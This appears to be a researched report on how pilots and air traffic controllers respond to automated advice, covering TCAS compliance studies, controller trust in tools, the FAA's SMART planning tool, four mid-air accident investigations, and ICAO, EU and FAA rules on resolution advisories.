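The 34% was mostly a result of the scoring method. The original method, called Method A, checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. But the international standard gives pilots five seconds to start responding, and then assumes an acceleration of 0.25 g, which changes vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS tells the pilot to level off. A pilot who responds exactly as the standard assumes has had three seconds to slow the climb:

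vertical speed after 8 seconds = 2,100 − (3 × 483) ≈ 650 feet per minute

The aircraft is still climbing, so Method A could count a correct response as a move in the wrong direction. The average vertical speed in such cases was above 2,100 feet per minute.

Method B, added in a later edition, compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the pilot could have reached by then, allowing 300 feet per minute for radar error. It counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction. Drozdowski and Michalski (2021) had written in *What's going on up there?*, an article on the first results, that pilots increased their vertical speed in about 40% of level-off advisories, but under Method B there was one such case in 759.

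It still found many poor responses, especially when TCAS told pilots to climb or descend:

| Response after eight seconds (Method B) | Climb or descend (270 advisories) | Level off (759 advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 31% | 63% |
| Right direction but too weak | 39% | 28% |
| No clear response | 23% | 4% |
| Wrong direction | 3% | Less than 1% |
| Excessive | 3% | 5% |

Pilots in level flight did worst. Of the 38 who received TCAS advisories to climb or descend, only two complied correctly and 24 showed no clear response. Extra time did not help much overall. Under Method B, pilots were correctly following 55% of advisories after eight seconds and 54% of those still active after 12 seconds.

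Radar measures pilots' responses to advisories imperfectly. The ground may receive an advisory up to four seconds late, so pilots often had more time to respond than the scoring counts, which makes their performance look better than it was. But the tracking software also smooths vertical speed, which can make a prompt response look slow. Michalski and Drozdowski thought onboard recordings would be needed to decide which scoring method is better.

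The weak responses to level-off advisories are probably less worrying than they look. These advisories typically interrupt a fast climb or descent that the controller had planned to end 1,000 feet from the other aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often level off only when they reach the cleared level. If so, they are following the controller's plan instead of TCAS, and the aircraft will stay separated as long as the plan works. Olszta and Olson analysed 36,689 advisories around American airports to find out whether some were a nuisance because the aircraft were already due to level off.

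Ignoring a command to climb or descend seems to matter more. In close encounters with only one advisory, the seven aircraft that followed such a command correctly passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of about 460 feet, compared with about 280 feet for the 26 that showed no clear response. The samples are small, and the other aircraft's movements also affected the gap, but the difference is in the expected direction.

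The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Some may have had the other aircraft in sight, some may have preferred the controller's instruction, and others may have been surprised. The figures therefore don't show how often pilots deliberately override TCAS. Surprise is plausible because there was only one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years.

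A few crews could not have received an advisory. In a 14-day sample of airline flights, TCAS was not operating on 1.4%, and on another 0.6% it was set to a mode that warns of traffic but gives no commands. Michalski and Drozdowski believed that most of the crews using that mode had selected it by mistake.

More recent compliance rates are hard to find. IATA, the airlines' trade association, collects flight data from its members, but its *SIRM Insights* (2025) says low participation limited its analysis of TCAS events from 2022 to 2024. According to IATA's *Safety Report Executive Summary and Safety Overview 2025*, its data exchange now includes Method B, which lets participating airlines compare their pilots' responses. The report's section on mid-air collisions does not include the results.

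### Letting the autopilot follow the advisory

Airbus has developed an autopilot mode that carries out TCAS resolution advisories. The company introduced it partly out of concern that pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. With the autopilot engaged, the aircraft changes its vertical speed as the advisory requires while the pilots monitor it, and they can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.

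Having the autopilot fly the manoeuvre addresses the two most common failures in the European data, weak responses and no response, which together occurred in 62% of the commands to climb or descend. If the autopilot starts the manoeuvre immediately instead of after five seconds, an aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute also gains an extra 125 feet, a substantial part of the 300 to 700 feet of vertical spacing that TCAS aims for.

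Automatic execution also leaves the pilot with only a veto, so a pilot who has good reason to reject an advisory must intervene within seconds. It is probably worth this drawback for TCAS, whose commands are simple and which coordinates with the other aircraft when both have it. Low compliance alone does not justify automatic execution, though, because it shows that pilots often respond badly but doesn't measure how often TCAS is wrong.

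It is also unclear how much the automatic mode has improved compliance. The European study found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but it did not separate aircraft with the mode from those without it. IATA's system can compare pilots' responses with autopilot status, so it could provide a better test if IATA published the figures.

### How British controllers learn when to trust a tool

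Recordings show what a controller did but seldom why. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also talked to 12 controllers, for an average of about an hour each, and to instructors at a training college. Their research is part of Project Bluebird, which is also developing the AI agents that instructors graded.

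The controllers had learned where each tool worked well and where it did not, rather than trusting or distrusting it as a whole. Procter and Rouncefield compare this to knowing the contours of a landscape. One controller recalled a tool that showed many potential conflicts whenever an aircraft needed to climb. At least half were not real, and the controller had to become good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another estimated that a tool was right about 90% of the time but was wary of certain situations, having been "caught out here before".

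The two controllers were giving impressions, possibly of different tools, but their accounts suggest that controllers look for warning signs in each case that would justify an override. They learn some of these signs from colleagues. British controllers work in watches, groups that share the same shift pattern, and members of a watch exchange tips about the tools. Different watches use the same tools somewhat differently. A new controller may therefore learn about a tool's weakness long before encountering it, but might also pick up a watch's misplaced confidence in the tool.

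In a second paper, *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) report that controllers check a tool when they recognise an unusual case in which they or a colleague know it can mislead, or when their understanding of how it works gives them reason to doubt it. They may then compare its output with that of other tools. They are trained never to rely solely on tools when making a decision.

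Controllers may use shortcuts and leave some intentions unspoken with an experienced colleague whose style they know, but they work more cautiously and explicitly with somebody newly qualified. A controller who is unsure about a tool might likewise leave more space between aircraft without ever rejecting its advice, and counts of rejected recommendations would not show this caution.

The same paper states that controllers could not manage current levels of traffic without decision-support tools such as conflict detection. This is hard to reconcile with the training rule if the rule means that controllers should check everything. A sector with 20 aircraft has 190 possible pairs, and checking them all at five seconds each would take nearly 16 minutes. Controllers can dismiss many pairs at a glance because the aircraft are at different levels or flying apart, but in heavy traffic they still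 need help deciding where to look.

The rule makes more sense if it applies to individual decisions. Before instructing an aircraft to climb, a controller can check the traffic above it as well as the conflict probe. The rule is much harder to apply when the tool has not flagged a pair of aircraft and nothing else has drawn attention to them, because the controller then makes no decision about them. Controllers can therefore follow the rule every time they issue an instruction and still depend on the tools for much of their work.

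Controllers probably also learn more from experience about a tool's false alerts, which they see often, than about its missed conflicts, which are more dangerous. They recognize a false alert within minutes, when the aircraft pass safely. They can also learn of a missed conflict by noticing it themselves, but if the aircraft stay apart because one of them happens to turn for another reason, nobody may learn that the tool missed it.

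British controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their qualification for a sector. Procter and Rouncefield cite this rule when discussing the skills controllers could lose if AI agents controlled traffic and people only supervised. The rule would protect those skills only if the hours had to include controlling by hand.

### SMART and the missing count of refusals

The FAA's SMART planning tool is the newest test in live operations of whether people reject software's recommendations. The FAA launched it on 21 September 2026 and on 10 November announced its extension to all 22 American en route centres. The tool only plans traffic flows, so controllers still separate aircraft, whatever routes they take.

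A planning recommendation passes through several people before an aircraft changes course. In the American system, managers at a national command centre coordinate reroutes with local traffic managers at the en route centres. A local manager can object, for example because a sector is short of staff or a storm is moving differently from the forecast. If the reroute goes ahead, a controller has to clear the aircraft to fly it, and can delay or change the clearance if other traffic is in the way.

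Several people can therefore stop a bad recommendation, but each may assume that another has checked it, as can happen when two people share a monitoring task. The local manager's review is a safeguard only if the manager has the time, information and authority to reject the recommendation.

The reported result so far is that 180 flights have been rerouted, which says little about this. If the software recommended 185 reroutes, managers accepted nearly all of them. If it recommended 900, they turned down most. To find out whether anyone really declines, the FAA would have to publish:

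- how many recommendations SMART made, and how many managers accepted unchanged, altered, rejected or let expire
- who rejected them, for what reason and after how long
- how often managers rejected recommendations that later weather and traffic showed to be poor, compared with good ones

The last comparison matters most, and it should be easier to make for traffic planning than for separation. After the storm, analysts can compare the forecast with the actual weather and see whether the crowded sector would have been overloaded, but they can only estimate what would have happened on the original routes.

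Lawmakers raised questions about the tool's testing and training in a letter of 9 October. Figures on rejected recommendations would help answer them by showing whether trained managers can recognise poor advice when using the tool in service. Traffic managers have much more time to decide than a controller facing a conflict alert, so if they rarely reject bad recommendations, lack of time would be a less convincing explanation.

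### Errors nobody noticed

Most of these records begin when a person or system detects something. An alert log omits conflicts that the software missed, and controllers can't tell an interviewer about errors they never discovered. Allendoerfer and colleagues also point out that voice recordings don't show what a controller knew when an alert sounded. A controller who says nothing may have checked the two aircraft and found them safe, or may not have noticed the alert.

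Counts of losses of separation don't reliably measure risk. *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, notes that aircraft can keep the required distance in an encounter that could still have ended badly, while some losses of separation carry little risk. If a controller accepts bad advice from software and the aircraft stay apart only because another pilot happens to ask for a different level, the official figures show a safe flight.

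Researchers could estimate the number of unnoticed errors by searching for them in two independent ways. Suppose controllers report 40 errors by a conflict probe in a year, and analysts who replay a sample of the same traffic with more accurate data find 50 in that sample, 20 of which the controllers had also reported. If all 40 reports concern the sampled traffic, the controllers caught 20 of the analysts' 50 errors, or 40%. Their 40 reports would then represent about 100 errors in total:

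estimated total = (40 × 50) ÷ 20 = 100

The two searches together found 70 different errors, so about 30 would have been missed by both. The true number missed would be higher if controllers and analysts tended to overlook the same errors, for instance because both relied on the same faulty altitude report.

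## Accident investigations

Accident investigators start with an undisputed error, and they can often use cockpit recordings, radar data and interviews to reconstruct second by second what each person heard and did. Four investigations concern cases where people and automation gave conflicting guidance, or where neither stopped a mistake in time.

| Event | What the automation did | What people did |
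|---|---|---|
| Yaizu, Japan, 2001 | TCAS gave two crews opposite commands | One crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction instead |
| Überlingen, Germany, 2002 | The visual conflict alert was off, but TCAS gave opposite commands | One crew followed the controller instead |
| Brazil, 2006 | Software changed a displayed altitude without any controller's input | A controller believed the new number |
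| Washington, 2025 | A conflict alert sounded, but TCAS suppressed its command | The controller responded with a question |

Software did not recommend the wrong manoeuvre in any of these events. The only clearly wrong advice, at Yaizu, came from a person. These accidents therefore provide no direct evidence on whether controllers would reject a bad recommendation from a machine.

### Yaizu: a descent for the wrong aircraft

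On 31 January 2001, Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people aboard, was climbing out of Tokyo towards 39,000 feet. Flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 aboard, was cruising at 37,000 feet on a crossing path. A trainee controller was working the sector under a supervisor. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission found that both had forgotten the DC-10, although its crew had reported their altitude six minutes earlier.

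The trainee had made 37 radio transmissions in nine minutes but only four in the roughly two minutes before the alert, so the danger became acute after the busiest period had passed.

| Seconds before the aircraft passed | What happened |
|---|---|
| 56 | A conflict alert appeared on the controllers' radar screen |
| 53–52 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
| 44 | The trainee began telling the 747 to descend |
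| 37–36 | TCAS commanded the DC-10 to descend and the 747 to climb |
| 33 | The trainee told the DC-10 to turn, but got no reply |
| 16 | The supervisor took over and told "flight 957" to descend, but there was no such flight |
| 9 | The supervisor told the 747 to climb, but got no reply |
| 5 | TCAS commanded the 747 to climb faster |

The commission found that the trainee had mistaken one aircraft for the other. The trainee apparently meant to tell the DC-10 to descend, which would have matched the command TCAS gave that aircraft seven seconds later.

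The 747's captain could see the DC-10 and assumed that the controller, who knew the whole traffic situation, wanted the 747 to pass below it. By the time TCAS commanded a climb, the captain had already reduced power. The captain told investigators that pulling up with so little thrust might have stalled the aircraft. But the 747 kept climbing for eight seconds after the TCAS command, so it had not yet begun the descent that the captain was reluctant to reverse.

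When the captain looked out of the window, the DC-10 seemed to be flying level, but its crew were descending as TCAS had commanded. An arrow on the 747's TCAS display showed the descent 17 seconds before the two aircraft passed each other.

For about 15 seconds the two aircraft descended together, with recorded altitudes roughly 100 feet apart or less. Six seconds before they passed each other, the DC-10's crew began to pull up, although TCAS was still commanding a descent. The 747's captain pushed the nose down further to avoid a collision, and estimated the vertical gap at about 10 metres. The 747's manoeuvres injured 100 people on board, nine of them seriously. Vertical acceleration reached −0.55 g, enough to throw anyone without a seat belt towards the ceiling, and 11 seconds later it was +1.59 g.

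The aviation safety entry *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* credits the 747 crew's avoiding action with preventing the collision. Both crews therefore saved their aircraft in the last seconds by flying against TCAS commands. This is a weak argument for disobeying TCAS, because they probably would not have needed to if the 747 crew had followed their first command. But it does show that a rule that pilots must obey TCAS needs some exception for those about to hit something they can see.

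The commission published an interim report in June 2001. *JAL near collision report released* (The Japan Times, 2001) described how the pilot kept descending after the warning system's prompt to climb. The danger of following a controller against TCAS was therefore public knowledge a year before it led to the deaths at Überlingen.

### Überlingen: two crews with different plans

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots and a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths over southern Germany, both under Zurich's control. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reported in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that the Zurich control room lacked several of its usual protections that evening.

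While technicians were changing how the system divided the airspace, controllers had to work in a fallback mode, which removed the visual conflict alert and raised the required radar separation from 5 to 7 nautical miles. The technicians also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The written notice mentioned the fallback mode but did not explicitly say that the visual alert would be missing, and neither controller on the night shift knew of the written instructions. A controller who does not know that an alert is off may take its silence to mean that there is no conflict.

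One of the two controllers had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The other was covering two workstations with separate radio frequencies and had to move between them to talk to the crew of a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen. The assistant in the room was not qualified to control traffic.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alert appeared at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre |
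| 116 | Karlsruhe made the first of 11 failed calls to Zurich |
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 | An audible conflict alert sounded in Zurich, but nobody heard it |
| 29 | The controller repeated the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS commanded the Boeing to descend faster |
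| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent, but the controller did not hear |
| 8 | TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb faster |

The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

The alert in Karlsruhe came 85 seconds before the Zurich controller first acted. A comparable alert in Zurich could have changed the outcome, since the controller would have had time to separate the aircraft before TCAS issued any command. Zurich's audible alert sounded 11 seconds after the controller's first instruction, too late to have prompted it.

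The Karlsruhe controllers are hard to blame for not broadcasting a warning on the emergency frequency, because their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own area, and they could not reach that controller. The BFU also could not determine whether either crew was listening to the frequency.

TCAS commanded the Tupolev's crew to climb as they were beginning to descend. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out the command, but the instructor, who was in command, answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend and said the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The navigator predicted that it would pass beneath them.

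According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller had not noticed the conflict in time and that the Tupolev's crew had continued to descend against the TCAS instruction. The BFU also blamed the organisation of the night shift and the way the aviation system had introduced TCAS, with incomplete and partly contradictory rules. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* noted that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently. The Tupolev's crew therefore had no single clear rule to follow when they made the wrong choice.

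### Why both crews should obey TCAS

Neither event shows that the TCAS solution was better than the controller's. At Überlingen, the Tupolev had already descended more than the 1,000 feet the controller wanted. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed safely below it.

The TCAS solution would have worked as well. The Boeing took about 12 seconds to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), losing roughly 150 feet. It then had 22 seconds left before the collision. At that rate, its total loss of height would have been:

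150 + (22 × 25) = 700 feet

Even if the Tupolev had stayed level instead of climbing as its TCAS instructed, the two aircraft would have been about 700 feet apart, at the upper end of the spacing that TCAS is designed to provide. They collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller's instruction to descend while the other crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend.

Giving the controller final authority would also produce a single plan, but only if the controller could relay it to both crews in time. Controllers speak to one aircraft at a time and may not know what TCAS has commanded. At Yaizu, neither crew replied to several instructions in the last half-minute, and at Überlingen the controller missed the Boeing's report. TCAS gives both crews coordinated commands almost simultaneously, which makes it the better final authority even where its choice of direction is no better than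 the controller's.

Timing makes it harder for pilots to obey TCAS. In both events, the controller's instruction began seven or eight seconds before the contradictory TCAS command, so the pilots had already started to follow the controller when the command came. This is likely to happen again, because a controller who reacts promptly to a late conflict alert will often speak just before TCAS issues a command. At Yaizu, the trainee had only 20 seconds between the alert and the TCAS command to the 747. Pilots therefore need to practise abandoning a manoeuvre they have begun, as well as choosing between two instructions.

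Japan's commission completed its final report eleven days after Überlingen. The commission asked the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization to state explicitly that pilots should comply with resolution advisories. BFU made a similar recommendation, and the organization amended its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*.

The reason to obey TCAS is that it was designed as a coordinated system. That reason does not apply to every number on a controller's screen. It also depends on both aircraft having working transponders, and in the accident in Brazil one aircraft did not have one.

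### Brazil: an altitude that no controller had assigned

On 29 September 2006, an Embraer Legacy business jet and Gol flight 1907, a Boeing 737, collided head-on at 37,000 feet over the state of Mato Grosso. The 737 crashed, killing all 154 people aboard (*B738 / E135, en-route, Mato Grosso Brazil, 2006*). The Legacy landed, and all seven people aboard survived.

Controllers had cleared the Legacy to fly at 37,000 feet. Its flight plan, set out in Code7700's *Case Study EMB-135BJ N600XL & GOL 1907*, called for that altitude as far as Brasília, then 36,000 feet, and later 38,000. Nobody told the crew to descend at Brasília, and they stayed at 37,000 feet. The 737 reached the same altitude on the same airway at 15:58, when the Legacy had just passed Brasília.

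Brazilian radar screens showed two altitudes side by side for each aircraft, according to AIN's *Brazil Cenipa report blames pilots, ATC in midair* (2008). The left one normally came from the aircraft's transponder. The right one could show the altitude a controller had assigned, but the software could also replace it with the altitude requested in the flight plan. It did this for the Legacy without alerting the controllers or requiring them to act, so the screen showed 36,000 feet where a controller would look for the Legacy's clearance.

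The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in the Brazilian investigation because the Legacy was registered in the United States and the 737 was built there. The NTSB criticised this feature in its *U.S. Summary Comments on the Draft Final Report of the Aircraft Accident*. AIN quotes the board's conclusion that the automatic change led the controller in the next sector, Sector 7, to misunderstand which altitude the Legacy was cleared for.

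*Why NTSB makes a wrong analysis of Gol flight 1907 accident*, a blog post that disputes the NTSB's analysis, quotes its argument that the automatic altitude change removed a way to catch errors, in addition to displaying a wrong number. Controllers who type in a new altitude themselves confirm what they have instructed and can check it against what the pilot reads back. If the software changes the number first, the display shows the new altitude before the controller has given the instruction, and the controller loses that check.

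The wrong number on the right was plausible because, as FlightGlobal explained, aircraft flying in the Legacy's direction on that airway should normally have used even-numbered levels such as 36,000 feet. A controller who expected the Legacy to be at that level would therefore have seen nothing odd in the number.

The number on the left could have exposed the error while the Legacy's transponder was working, because the two altitudes would have differed. When the ground stopped receiving the transponder signal, the software substituted a height from air defence radar. This height was too inexact for separating civil aircraft, and AIN reports that it confused the controller about the jet's real altitude. The label then showed it beside an altitude the crew had never received clearance for.

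The loss of the transponder signal removed both the controller's best evidence of the jet's altitude and the last system that might have saved the aircraft if the controller was wrong. Without that signal, the 737's TCAS could not detect the Legacy. The Legacy's own TCAS was not active, according to *Gol Transportes Aéreos Flight 1907*.

The two countries' investigators disagreed about how much the display mattered. The NTSB called it a "latent error", meaning a design flaw that could go unnoticed until circumstances exposed it, because two different kinds of information looked identical on the screen. According to Aviation Safety's *Revisiting The Brazilian Midair*, the Brazilian authorities replied that controllers had always worked with the system this way. That reply has some merit, since experienced controllers should have known that the number could change by itself. But years of use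 without an accident are weak evidence that the design was safe if the requested and assigned altitudes were nearly always the same.

Brazil's accident investigation centre, CENIPA, faulted both the controllers and the Legacy's pilots, who had not realised that their TCAS was off. The NTSB held that air traffic control had put two properly flown aircraft on a collision course. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB complained that CENIPA had acknowledged weaknesses in air traffic control but had not analysed them sufficiently or included them in its conclusions about the cause. Both agencies had a stake in the findings, since CENIPA belonged to the Brazilian air force, which also ran the country's air traffic control, and the NTSB represented the country whose pilots had been flying the Legacy.

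The display could not have caused the accident by itself. According to AIN's summary of the Brazilian report, controllers routinely gave incomplete clearances and transferred the Legacy incorrectly between sectors. Before the final report, FlightGlobal reported that the Legacy's crew had also selected a wrong radio frequency, which made the mistake harder to correct. The automatic change explains why a controller could believe that the jet was at 36,000 feet, but other failures allowed that belief to go uncorrected.

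The Brazilian collision is a reason to doubt automation, or at least to ask where its information comes from. This is compatible with obeying TCAS, which bases its commands on current measurements. The altitude on the Brazilian label was copied from an old plan, and controllers had much longer to check it than pilots have to respond to a TCAS command. Calling the Legacy soon after it passed Brasília to confirm its altitude would have taken a few seconds and endangered nobody.

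### Washington: an alert without a solution

On the night of 29 January 2025, an airliner carrying 64 people and a US Army helicopter carrying three collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing everyone aboard both aircraft. A conflict alert appeared in the tower 26 seconds before the collision, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about an airliner circling to land on runway 33. The instructor pilot replied that the crew had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller approved. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong lights among several airplanes approaching in the dark. Radio interference had also cut out the word "circling", which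 could have told the crew that the airliner would cross their route.

*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026) reports that the alert began when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart, while the controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. Six seconds after the alert began, the controller asked the Army helicopter's crew whether they had the airliner in sight, and three seconds later told them to pass behind it. But someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of that instruction. The instructor pilot again reported an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation. The controller approved this about 15 seconds before the collision.

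The controller does not appear to have ignored the alert. The response came far sooner than the 78-second median in the FAA's earlier recordings, and the controller later said the alert had shown the helicopter much closer to the airliner than it should have been.

The controller responded quickly but asked a question instead of issuing the safety alert that FAA rules call for in such a situation. A safety alert gives a pilot the position of the other aircraft and, if feasible, an instruction to turn, climb or descend immediately. The controller did not tell the helicopter crew where to look and never warned the airliner. The NTSB suggested that asking a question took less mental effort than composing a safety alert, which matters to an overloaded controller with only seconds to act.

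A proper safety alert could plausibly have prevented the collision. If the controller had started one 20 seconds before impact and taken six seconds to say it, and the airliner's pilots had taken five seconds to react, nine seconds would have remained. With the acceleration that TCAS assumes, changing vertical speed by 1,500 feet per minute would have moved the airliner nearly 200 feet from its original path in that time. That is far less than the normal separation minimum but probably enough to miss the helicopter. If the controller had hesitated for another five seconds, the airliner would have moved only about 60 feet.

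The NTSB was also concerned about the alerts themselves. Staff said they heard them often, and radar replays showed five separate activations in the 18 minutes before the collision. The software used three methods to detect conflicts, but the alert looked and sounded the same whichever method triggered it, so the controller had to work out whether it concerned two aircraft that were already diverging or two that were about to collide.

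Wilson (2026), who led the NTSB's work on the controllers' performance, called desensitisation "a concern". There is little evidence that it affected this controller, who responded quickly. Frequent alerts might have made the response less forceful without making it slower, but nobody can tell from one event whether they did. The NTSB supported its concern with the FAA study's estimates of nuisance alerts, which are probably too high. The NTSB's formal statement of the accident's causes includes the controllers' failure to issue safety alerts, but does not mention nuisance alerts in the tower.

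A collision at North Las Vegas in July 2022 provides more direct evidence of desensitisation. The controller warned neither aircraft and described the conflict alert as "white noise" because it went off so often, according to AVweb's *NTSB Final Report In On Fatal 2022 North Las Vegas Collision*. The controller was also tired from extensive overtime, so desensitisation was not the only explanation.

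After the Washington accident, the NTSB recommended that alerts show how severe a conflict is, and that controllers receive training on the improved system. An FAA manager had testified that the software could use different colours or sounds for its three detection methods. An estimate of the time left would be more useful, because the detection method doesn't indicate urgency. At a closing speed of about 200 knots, for example, 1.6 nautical miles would take 29 seconds to cover, and a controller who saw that figure would know to give an instruction instead of asking a question.

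The airliner's TCAS issued a traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic") about 20 seconds before the collision, but no resolution advisory, the command to manoeuvre that the pilots were trained to obey. TCAS suppresses resolution advisories below 900 feet during descent because aircraft near airports often pass close to each other in normal operations, which would trigger many unnecessary commands. The pilots were not allowed to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

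The NTSB simulated the encounter with a newer collision avoidance system, ACAS Xa. With the existing altitude limits, it would have warned the crew about eight seconds earlier but still given no command. When the investigators allowed commands down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%. The simulation covered only this encounter, so it did not measure how many unnecessary climbs a lower limit would cause near the ground. The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether a lower limit would be safe before requiring it.

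### The flights that never reach an investigator

Investigators know which warning mattered and which aircraft were converging, so the right action looks more obvious to them than it was at the time. The Washington controller had heard several other alerts that evening, and the Yaizu captain had a plausible reason to think that descending was safer. Recordings can reduce this problem by showing what information people had at each moment, but they cannot show how likely each possibility seemed to them.

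A second distortion comes from studying only the cases that went badly. When a controller doubts a displayed altitude, asks the pilot and corrects it, there is usually no accident report. Successful reliance on automation may also go largely unrecorded unless a collision was very narrowly avoided. The Answer Detroit's *Distracted controllers allowed planes to come dangerously close on a San Diego* reports that in August 2023, distracted tower controllers in San Diego let a private jet come within 100 feet of hitting an airliner on a runway. An automated surface surveillance system alerted the controller, and the jet climbed away. No comparable record exists of all the alerts and overrides that prevented accidents earlier.

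Accident records cannot show how risky it is to follow one source of advice over another without a count of all the encounters in which the two conflicted, including those that ended safely. Suppose that TCAS contradicted a controller in 1,000 encounters, that crews followed TCAS in 900 and the controller in 100, and that one encounter in each group ended in a collision. The records would contain one collision of each kind, even though following the controller was nine times as dangerous. The argument for obeying TCAS after Yaizu and Überlingen therefore has to rest on how the system coordinates two aircraft, not on the number of accidents.

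A lack of accidents can be weak evidence of safety, as the traffic around Washington shows. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters there came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other roughly 15,200 times, or about 390 times a month, without colliding. If every encounter had carried the same independent risk, this record would still have been compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as about one collision per 5,000 encounters, or one every 13 months.

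## Operating rules and regulation

Aviation rules require people to obey some automated outputs and to judge others before acting. A pilot who receives a TCAS resolution advisory must follow it, even if it contradicts the controller's instructions. A controller who receives a conflict alert must work out the reason for it before deciding what to do. The difference makes sense because TCAS issues a command that it can coordinate with the other aircraft, whereas a conflict alert contains no solution to obey. Software that recommends solutions to controllers falls between the two, and European regulators are still drafting the rules for it.

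### TCAS before the controller

Guidance that pilots should follow TCAS over the controller existed before the Überlingen collision, but it was hard to find. *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sent to governments two months after the collision, cites a list of training objectives from 1997. (ACAS is the international name for TCAS and similar systems.) Under these objectives, a pilot who received conflicting instructions "should follow the RA", or resolution advisory. Other provisions warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, or left pilots responsible for whatever action would best avert a collision. An attachment lists eight sets of documents that dealt with the system. ICAO asked governments to make sure that airlines included procedures for responding to advisories in their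 manuals, and trained and tested pilots on them.

ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment* now requires pilots who receive a resolution advisory (RA) to "follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, and forbids them to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the RA. The EU adopted almost the same words in rule SERA.11014. Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU, and its Civil Aviation Authority publishes the text as *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*.

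Both versions make an exception if following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. ICAO adds that stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings take precedence, so in these cases the pilot follows a different automated warning. Seeing the other aircraft is not a listed exception. ICAO warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory, particularly at night.

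The American version is less binding and allows more discretion. According to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), "RAs take precedence over any ATC instructions", but this is an advisory circular without the force of law, and it mostly "advises" crews to comply. The binding federal regulation on clearances, 14 CFR 91.123, lets a pilot depart from a clearance in response to a resolution advisory (RA) but does not require it.

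The circular also lets a crew decline an advisory if they can see the aircraft that caused it and can ensure separation themselves. They must be certain that it is the right aircraft and that it poses no danger of collision. A crew that declines effectively takes over responsibility for staying clear of that aircraft.

The FAA does not want crews to dismiss an advisory as a nuisance, since they may be unable to judge in real time whether the threat is valid. If an autopilot designed to fly advisories fails to follow one, the pilot should disconnect it and follow the advisory by hand.

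A clause in ICAO's procedures also preserves pilots' right to use their "best judgement and full authority" to avoid a collision, which seems to contradict the priority rule. UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* similarly leaves the pilot in command responsible for the action that will best avert a collision. Such a clause makes more sense as a provision for unforeseen emergencies, such as the last seconds at Yaizu. Read literally, it would let a pilot follow the controller whenever the controller's plan seemed better, and the priority rule would achieve little.

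The rule also has limited reach. The European Commission (2025) requires a recent version of the system on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers. Pilots of many smaller aircraft therefore receive no advisory and have only the controller's instruction to follow.

### What controllers must stop doing

When a pilot reports a resolution advisory, a European controller "shall not attempt to modify the aircraft flight path" until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. ICAO has the same rule, which the reference article *ATCO Actions in Case of Loss of Separation* reproduces.

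*Chapter 2. General Control* of FAA Order 7110.65, the agency's manual for controllers, forbids only instructions that are contrary to the manoeuvre the crew has reported. TCAS commands are vertical, so an American controller may still turn the aircraft, which a European controller may not do. A turn could help if a third aircraft is nearby, but it gives the crew another instruction to deal with while they are responding to TCAS.

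Both prohibitions take effect only when a pilot reports a TCAS command, so they do not cover the seconds before the report, when a contradictory instruction is most likely. At Überlingen, the controller repeated the order to descend before either crew had reported a command, seven seconds after TCAS issued them. A controller who did the same today would not be violating either prohibition. Until a pilot reports, safety depends on the pilots following TCAS.

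The American rule creates a similar problem for the second aircraft. Controllers must not assume that it is also responding to an advisory unless its crew says so, and must keep giving it instructions as appropriate. If both aircraft have TCAS, the second crew has probably received a command too but been too busy to report it. The controller may then contradict that command while following the manual.

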